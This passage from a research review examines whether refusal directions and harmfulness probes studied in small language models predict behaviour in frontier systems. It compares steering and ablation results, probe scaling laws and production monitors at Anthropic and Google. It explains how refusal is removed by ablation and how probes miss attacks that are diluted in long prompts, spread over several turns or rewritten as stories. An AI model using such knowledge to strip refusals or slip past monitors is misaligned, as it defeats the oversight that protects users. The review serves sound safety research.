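Arditi and colleagues stopped refusals by ablation in models of up to 72 billion parameters. This need not contradict the Llama 2 result, because the amount that ablation removes depends on the size of the activation. In the example above, it removes 6 from the small model's refusal coordinate and 24 from the larger one's, so both end at zero. Subtracting a fixed vector of length 6 brings only the small model's coordinate to zero, even though both models depend on the direction in the same way.

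*COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) compared adding and removing the refusal direction at two model sizes in each of three families. It chose directions by how closely the steered activations resembled those of the opposite class, without using the model's replies. The plain method ablates the direction at every layer but adds it at only one. The affine method, from Marshall and colleagues, does both at a single layer. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests the models answered after the direction was removed, and the percentage of harmless requests they refused after it was added.

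| Chat model | Plain removal | Plain addition | Affine removal | Affine addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 62 | 100 | 84 | 98 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 85 | 70 | 78 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91 | 79 | 81 | 95 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 88 | 69 | 57 | 63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47 | 100 | 78 | 98 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0 | 2 | 53 | 76 |

(The plain figures combine results from a modified setting with the reported differences from the standard one, so rounding may put them off by a point.)

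Adding the vector works less well in the larger model of every family. This is better evidence for the trend than the Llama 2 study because the vector is the full difference between the harmful and harmless averages. It moves a typical harmless request to the typical harmful score regardless of activation size, so a vector that is too short can't easily explain the weaker effect. In Llama-3.1 70B, setting the score to the harmful average at one layer makes the model refuse only 30% of harmless requests.

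Plain removal still works well in the two largest models. It fails in Gemma 2 27B, which may be because the direction is poor, since harmful and harmless requests have unusually similar activations in that model.

Addition acts at one layer and ablation at all of them, which may explain part of the difference between their results. Affine removal also acts at a single layer, and it too weakens with size in all three families. Larger models usually have more later layers that could undo a single-layer intervention. Adding the vector at every layer, or ablating it at only one, would help show whether the difference comes from the operation or the number of layers.

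Addition also depends heavily on which direction the experimenter picks. When Siu and colleagues selected a direction while telling Llama-3.1 70B to refuse everything, plain addition with that direction fell from 70% to 46%, but plain removal fell by only 2 points.

### Newer comparisons across sizes

No newer study appears to measure the effect of adding a refusal vector at three or more sizes of one model family. *COSMIC* comes closest, with pairs of models from the same family, but two sizes can't show the shape of a trend.

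*SteeringSafety* (2025) found that the two best methods of suppressing refusal were more than 50% effective on every model except Gemma 2 2B, a small one. This result does not suggest that control simply weakens with model size. The paper did not benchmark adding refusal because that tends to produce blanket refusal.

*Refusal Steering* (2025) removed refusals on politically sensitive topics from models of 4 and 80 billion parameters. The larger model kept 99% of its safety refusals, while refusal rates on JailbreakBench fell to 78% and 55% in two versions of the smaller one. The paper suggests that the larger model represents different kinds of refusal more separately. Size may not be the cause, because the larger model, unlike the smaller one, is a mixture of experts, in which only part of the network processes each token.

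Larger models may sometimes recover from steering as they write. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), Llama-3.3 70B corrected itself in 3.8% of trials after steering had pushed it off topic, compared with less than 1% for four smaller models. Such recovery can't explain the Llama 2 result, because a model that only picks a letter can't correct itself. Steering can also still work in larger models. *VERS* (2026) tuned the strength for each model and shortened the written reasoning of Qwen3 models at every tested size up to 235 billion parameters.

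## What small-model results predict about frontier systems

Frontier systems are the most capable models that companies such as Anthropic and Google deploy. Most are probably much larger than the models tested so far, and outsiders can't read their activations, so outsiders can only forecast whether small-model results carry over to them. The answer may be different for the presence of a harmfulness signal, how well a probe detects it, whether it controls refusal, and how well detection holds up against attacks and unusual inputs.

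### What scaling laws have predicted so far

The best-tested forecasts concern probe error. On open base models, Wu and Wei found that with enough labelled examples, probe error follows a scaling law, which means here that it falls as a power of model size:

E(N) = A·N^(−α)

Here N is the number of parameters in billions, and A and α are constants that depend on the model family, the task and the type of probe. Each prediction came from fitting the law to the smallest models in a family, at least three of them, and extrapolating to the next size up. Of 72 predictions across six tasks and three families, 72% were within 0.02 of the measured error and 97% were within 0.05.

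Those figures are less impressive than they sound, because models of neighbouring sizes have similar errors anyway. Assuming that the next model will have the same error as the last one gives a median miss of 26% of the measured error, compared with 19% for the law. In 53 of the 72 cases, the measured error was 0.1 or lower, so a miss of 0.02 was at least a fifth of it.

The law does better on a longer forecast, which is a harder test. Fitted only on Qwen2.5 models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, it predicted the error at 72 billion to within 0.02 in 73% of cases, compared with 18% when assuming no change from 3 billion. That range is about four and a half doublings, so the law can hold over a fairly long extrapolation. But the test covers only 11 combinations of probe and task in one model family, whose developer probably trained all seven sizes in much the same way.

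### Ten doublings

Going from 1 billion parameters to about 1 trillion takes ten doublings, and going from 72 billion to 1.2 trillion takes about four. Each doubling multiplies probe error by 2^(−α), and small differences in this factor compound. The table shows how much of the original error would remain if the law kept holding. The factors come from five families of open base models, on a task in which the probe tells true factual statements from false ones.

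| Family | Factor per doubling | Error left after 4 doublings | Error left after 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.76 | 33% | 6% |
| Gemma-4 | 0.79 | 39% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.86 | 55% | 22% |
| OLMo-3 | 0.89 | 63% | 31% |
| Ministral-3 | 0.93 | 75% | 48% |

After ten doublings, a model that scaled like Qwen3.5 would have 6% of its original error, and one that scaled like Ministral-3 would have 48%. Including the other five tasks widens the range. Wu and Wei's probe that reads every layer has values of α from 0.04 to 0.63 across all combinations of task and family. Ten doublings would leave 76% of the error at the lowest value and 1% at the highest.

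The main uncertainty is which family's law the frontier model follows, and the error in fitting each law matters less. For Qwen2.5 on the truth task, α is 0.22 with a standard error of 0.02, and moving it two standard errors either way changes the remaining error from 22% to 17% or 29%. A developer can reduce the uncertainty about which law applies by probing a few small models from the same family as its frontier system, but an outsider who has only open models from other families can't.

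The law must also stop holding at some point if some labels are wrong, because even a perfect probe would disagree with them. Within the tested range, the fits put the lowest reachable error at no more than 0.002, so the data show no levelling off yet and can't show where it would start.

### Presence

The safest forecast is that a frontier model's activations carry some signal of harm that a linear rule can read. In Wu and Wei's experiments, probe error fell with model size for every task and model family. In Llorente-Saguer's survey, the signal showed no sign of weakening as Qwen3.5 grew to 9 billion parameters.

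In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes on activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their simplest probe computes a weighted sum of one middle layer's activations at each token, then averages the sums over the prompt. It catches 86% of short attack requests and flags 1% of ordinary coding prompts.

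The probe also flags 11% of harmless security questions, such as how a well-known data breach worked. These questions share much of their subject matter with attack requests, so the probe can't be detecting only the topic of hacking. Its AUROC for separating attack requests from harmless security questions is between 0.76 and 0.98, based on the bounds used earlier for the probes of Wang and colleagues. Differences in wording could account for part of this separation, and the probe's training data included harmless questions of this kind.

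In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) used a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4 to detect harm related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with good results. Both results are evidence that large deployed models contain harmfulness representations, but only for narrow kinds of harm on which the developers had plenty of training data. They don't test the scaling law, because neither company has published these models' parameter counts.

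### Detection quality

Even an exact forecast of AUROC would leave TPR at 1% FPR uncertain. To see how uncertain, assume that scores are normally distributed, with spread s₀ for harmless prompts and s₁ for harmful ones, and that the two averages are a distance m apart. Then

AUROC = Φ(m / √(s₀² + s₁²))

TPR at 1% FPR = Φ((m − 2.33·s₀) / s₁)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The 2.33 is there because 1% of harmless prompts score more than 2.33 spreads above their average. AUROC treats the two spreads alike, but TPR doesn't. The table keeps AUROC at 0.98 and changes only the spreads.

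| Harmless spread | Harmful spread | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.98 | 87% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 72% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.98 | 48% |

A wide spread of harmless scores is the problematic case, and it is likely for a public chatbot, whose users ask about everything from recipes to toxicology. Forecasting the miss rate directly avoids this problem. Wu and Wei refitted their laws to the miss rate at 1% FPR, and for the probe that reads every layer the typical deviation was 0.022 to 0.058, compared with 0.024 to 0.036 for probe error. This shows that the law's form also suits the miss rate. However, they fitted it to models they had already measured, so the result doesn't show that the law can predict the miss rate of a larger model.

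Probes make more errors on jailbreaks than on plain requests. When Wu and Wei placed harmful requests and matched harmless ones inside jailbreak templates, probe error fell to 0.10 only in the 14-, 32- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. If scores for harmful and harmless requests are equally spread, a probe with that error would detect only 30% of harmful requests at a 1% false positive rate.

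A frontier system also differs from the models behind the laws in ways that have nothing to do with parameter count. Wu and Wei checked several of them on the truth task:

- **Post-training.** On the seven chat versions of Qwen2.5, the laws fitted to the base models overestimated the error every time, by 0.084 on average. On the chat version of Qwen3.5 27B, they slightly underestimated it.
- **Mixture of experts.** Such a network has a total size and a smaller active size, the part it uses for each token. A Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters in total and 3 billion active had an error of 0.044. The law gives 0.028 for the total size and 0.089 for the active size.
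- **Length of training.** For OLMo-3 7B, the error fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.111 in the released base model, with no change in the number of parameters.

Together these could easily shift a forecast by half or more. A forecaster who knew the exact total size of that Qwen3.5 model would still have predicted an error about a third too low. Outsiders usually don't know a closed system's size or how long the developer trained it.

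Comparisons between probes and separate classifiers also depend heavily on the choice of test. In Llorente-Saguer's survey, probes on chat models of around 1 billion parameters nearly matched a classifier several times that size. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025) that linear probes performed about as well as a classifier 2% the size of the monitored model. This difference could arise even if larger models are no harder to read, because the survey used plain requests, while Anthropic was trying to detect jailbreaks, on which a probe has much more room to fail.

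### Probes in production at Anthropic

Anthropic's later system gives the clearest picture of how a probe performs on real traffic. It uses a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a first filter. The probe reads activations from the whole exchange, including the reply as the model writes it, and passes suspicious exchanges to a separate classifier made from a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores:

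z = 0.55·z(probe) + 0.45·z(classifier)

In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on production traffic in a shadow deployment, which scores real exchanges without acting on the result. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. The full system's false-alarm rate can't be much above 0.05%, since every false alarm is a refusal. The miss rate on real traffic is unknown, because nobody knows how many harmful exchanges went unflagged.

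Almost all of the 5.5% must be harmless unless the second stage lets through a great deal, so the probe works at a much looser threshold than 1% FPR. A small-model result could therefore be useful even if the probe has a mediocre TPR at 1% FPR, because the probe could still be a good first filter. According to Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the new system needs about 1% more compute, compared with 23.7% for the company's first version.

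The refusal rate on production traffic fell from 0.38% in the first version to 0.05% in the version with the probe, but this drop owes more to other changes than to the probe. Cunningham and colleagues report 0.073% for their own version of the previous-generation design, and 0.036% to 0.038% for two intermediate designs without probes. The probe therefore helps mainly by reducing compute.

The probe does well on its own in a stricter laboratory test. Cunningham and colleagues tested each detector on about 7,000 jailbreak attempts by human testers, with its threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The probe on Claude Sonnet 4 let through about 1.4% of attacks, almost as few as the classifier made from Haiku 4.5. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifier did, a difference that a 0.1% refusal rate on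 general conversations would not show.

The probe differs from those used on small models in two ways. It reads every layer, and its results got worse as Cunningham and colleagues removed layers. They also average its scores over 16 neighbouring tokens in training so that one alarming word can't trigger it. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) explains that a probe that scores text as it arrives tends to overreact to individual technical terms, which raises false alarms among professionals who use those terms legitimately. The paper describes a probe trained to require evidence from several parts of the text, and reports better results than existing streaming probes on several datasets about weapons. It also reports that probing the outputs of the attention and MLP components works better than probing the residual stream, which nearly all the small-model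 studies used.

The production figures for Claude and the test results for Gemini come from the developers themselves. *Constitutional Classifiers++* passed peer review for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, but reviewers don't normally rerun experiments, and they couldn't have rerun this one without Anthropic's traffic. Wu and Wei's experiments on open models are easier for outsiders to check because anyone can download the models. One of the two works at Anthropic.

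### Control over refusal

Small-model results are less useful for predicting causal control in frontier models. Arditi and colleagues suppressed refusal by ablating a direction in chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, so a frontier model probably also has a direction that matters for refusal, but how much control it gives is unclear. In the comparison by Siu and colleagues, adding a refusal direction at one layer worked less well in the larger model of every family, and the curve fitted to three Llama 2 models is no basis for extrapolating.

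Many frontier systems now write out their reasoning before they answer, which neither the twelve small models nor Llama 2 did in these experiments. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, steered a reasoning model away from refusing. When they kept the reasoning it had written without steering, steering turned fewer than half of its refusals into compliance. Removing the reasoning made steering considerably more effective, and letting the model write new reasoning under steering reversed nearly all refusals. Some of the effect remained when they stopped steering but kept the new reasoning.

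A plausible explanation is that the model's own reasoning becomes part of its input. If that reasoning already favors refusing, steering has to overcome it as well as the original request. Refusal in this model therefore depends on the written reasoning as well as on the activations at any one moment.

That weakens the single-direction account without refuting it. When steering could also influence the reasoning, it worked about as well as in ordinary chat models, so the direction still matters. A single intervention just before the final answer may come too late. Yang and colleagues tested only one model, with 8 billion parameters, which its developer had trained to imitate a larger system's reasoning. They point out that they can't repeat the experiment on proprietary models, which don't show their unaltered reasoning.

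Tool use may also matter. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) found that eight open models refused fewer harmful requests when they could act through tools than in conversation, although harm could still be read from their activations.

Only the developer of a closed model can run steering or ablation on it, or produce a variant with refusal removed. A refusal direction in a closed frontier model therefore matters mostly to the developer and to anyone who might later obtain the weights.

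### Robustness to long prompts and attacks

Probe failures in small and medium-sized models carry over to frontier systems better than high probe scores do. Wang and colleagues found that probes failed on data from unfamiliar sources, and Kramár and colleagues saw the same kind of failure on Gemini 2.5 Flash when inputs got longer or came from attackers.

The table compares three of their detectors: the simple linear probe that averages over all tokens, the improved probe they selected, and Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, instructed to classify the prompt. The upper rows give the percentage of harmless prompts flagged, and the lower rows give the percentage of attacks missed.

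| Test prompts | Averaging linear probe | Selected probe | Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmless prompts flagged* | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Security questions | 11.4 | 6.7 | 14.1 |
| Long prompts | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| *Attacks missed* | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.7 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Attacks in long prompts | 99.1 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Multi-turn attacks | 63.3 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
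| Known jailbreaks | 70.5 | 2.4 | 8.7 |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6 | 42.5 | 20.7 |

The averaging probe misses 99% of attacks in long prompts because harmless text dilutes them. Suppose each token of an attack scores +5 and each harmless token −1. A 100-token attack on its own averages +5. If someone places it in a 900,000-token prompt full of computer code, roughly the length Kramár and colleagues used for their long prompts, the average falls to −0.999, almost the same as a harmless prompt's −1. The model may represent the attack just as clearly in both cases, even though the probe misses it in the long prompt.

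Taking the highest token score instead avoids dilution but makes false alarms more likely as prompts get longer. If each token in a harmless prompt had an independent one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, a 1,000-token prompt would cause a false alarm 0.1% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time. One probe that used maximum scores caught every attack in long prompts but flagged 82% of harmless ones.

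Max-pooling in Llorente-Saguer's survey is also sensitive to prompt length, so a threshold set on single short requests may be useless on a long document. The survey's high AUROC doesn't rule this out, because its prompts didn't test for it.

The selected probe first passes the activations through a small neural network, so it is no longer linear. It then computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest one, so an attack needs several suspicious tokens close together to trigger it. With these changes, a probe trained only on short prompts misses 3% of attacks in long ones. Training an older design on long prompts also solves the problem, but was 22 times as expensive.

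The selected probe still misses 42% of attacks rewritten as stories, twice as many as the prompted Gemini. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't substantially reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Their findings nonetheless informed probes that Google has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues also suggest sending the prompts on which the probe is unsure, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination had a lower error than either detector alone, although the error bars are wide.

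Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts to get Anthropic's system to answer eight questions about weapons. They found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of the questions, and no attack that worked on all eight.

That is encouraging but weaker evidence of progress than it may appear. At the previous-generation system's rate, the same number of attempts would be expected to find 3.7 such vulnerabilities. If attempts were independent, a system that was no better would still show one or none about 12% of the time. The result also reflects the whole system rather than the probe alone, since a separate classifier checks what the probe escalates. When Cunningham and colleagues tested an earlier two-stage design without probes, experts working outside the bounty programme found universal attacks, using considerable effort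 and automated tools.

None of this evidence links robustness to model size. In one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, changing the probe's design cut the miss rate on long-prompt attacks from 99% to 3%. A difference that large could obscure almost any effect of model size, so a forecast of robustness based on parameter count alone would be nearly useless.

### A measurement that could settle the disagreement

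There is good evidence that larger models are easier to read with probes. Probe error falls as model size increases across families and tasks, and probes on larger models need fewer labeled examples. In Qwen2.5, a probe on the smallest model needed about 8,200 examples to get halfway from chance to its best error on the truth task, while a probe on the largest needed about 240.

One argument against expecting small-model findings to transfer is that the failures on unfamiliar prompts were often worse on the larger models in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Deployed systems also reason, take long inputs and face determined attackers, conditions that most small-model experiments left out.

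The two groups may both be right, because Wu and Wei compare model sizes on a fixed kind of test, while the sceptics' best examples change the kind of input. Harmfulness could be easier to detect in a larger model on familiar prompts, yet a probe trained on those prompts could still fail on a long document full of code. Deciding between the two views requires an experiment that varies model size and the kind of input separately.

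A developer could run this experiment on one model family, from about 1 billion parameters up to its frontier model. At every size, the developer would train the same probe design on the same short minimal pairs and set a threshold that flags 1% of a separate set of harmless prompts. It would then use that threshold to test each probe on new short pairs, and again on those new pairs placed in long documents, jailbreak templates and tool outputs. The second test would also include exchanges in which the model reasons before answering.

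The developer should forecast the frontier model's miss rate rather than its AUROC, and publish the forecast before measuring the model. AUROC would barely distinguish the competing predictions. For Qwen2.5 on the truth task, the law predicts an error of 0.033 at 1 trillion parameters, and the measured error at 72 billion is 0.056. If the error stopped falling at 72 billion, it would be only 0.023 higher than the law predicts, and the law is often off by 0.02. If harmful and harmless scores have equal spreads, the two errors correspond to miss rates of 39% and 53% at 1% FPR, and 1,000 harmful prompts would be enough to detect that difference. Setting the threshold reliably would take more harmless prompts, perhaps 10,000, so that it depends on the 100 highest-scoring ones.

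If the miss rate on short pairs matched the forecast and the extra misses on difficult inputs decreased as models grew, larger models would be easier to monitor from their activations. If the extra misses stayed the same or increased, small-model scores would be a poor guide to performance in deployment, even if the scaling law held perfectly. An outside evaluator with access to activations could run the same test, and the developer could release the probe scores without the weights so that others could check the result.
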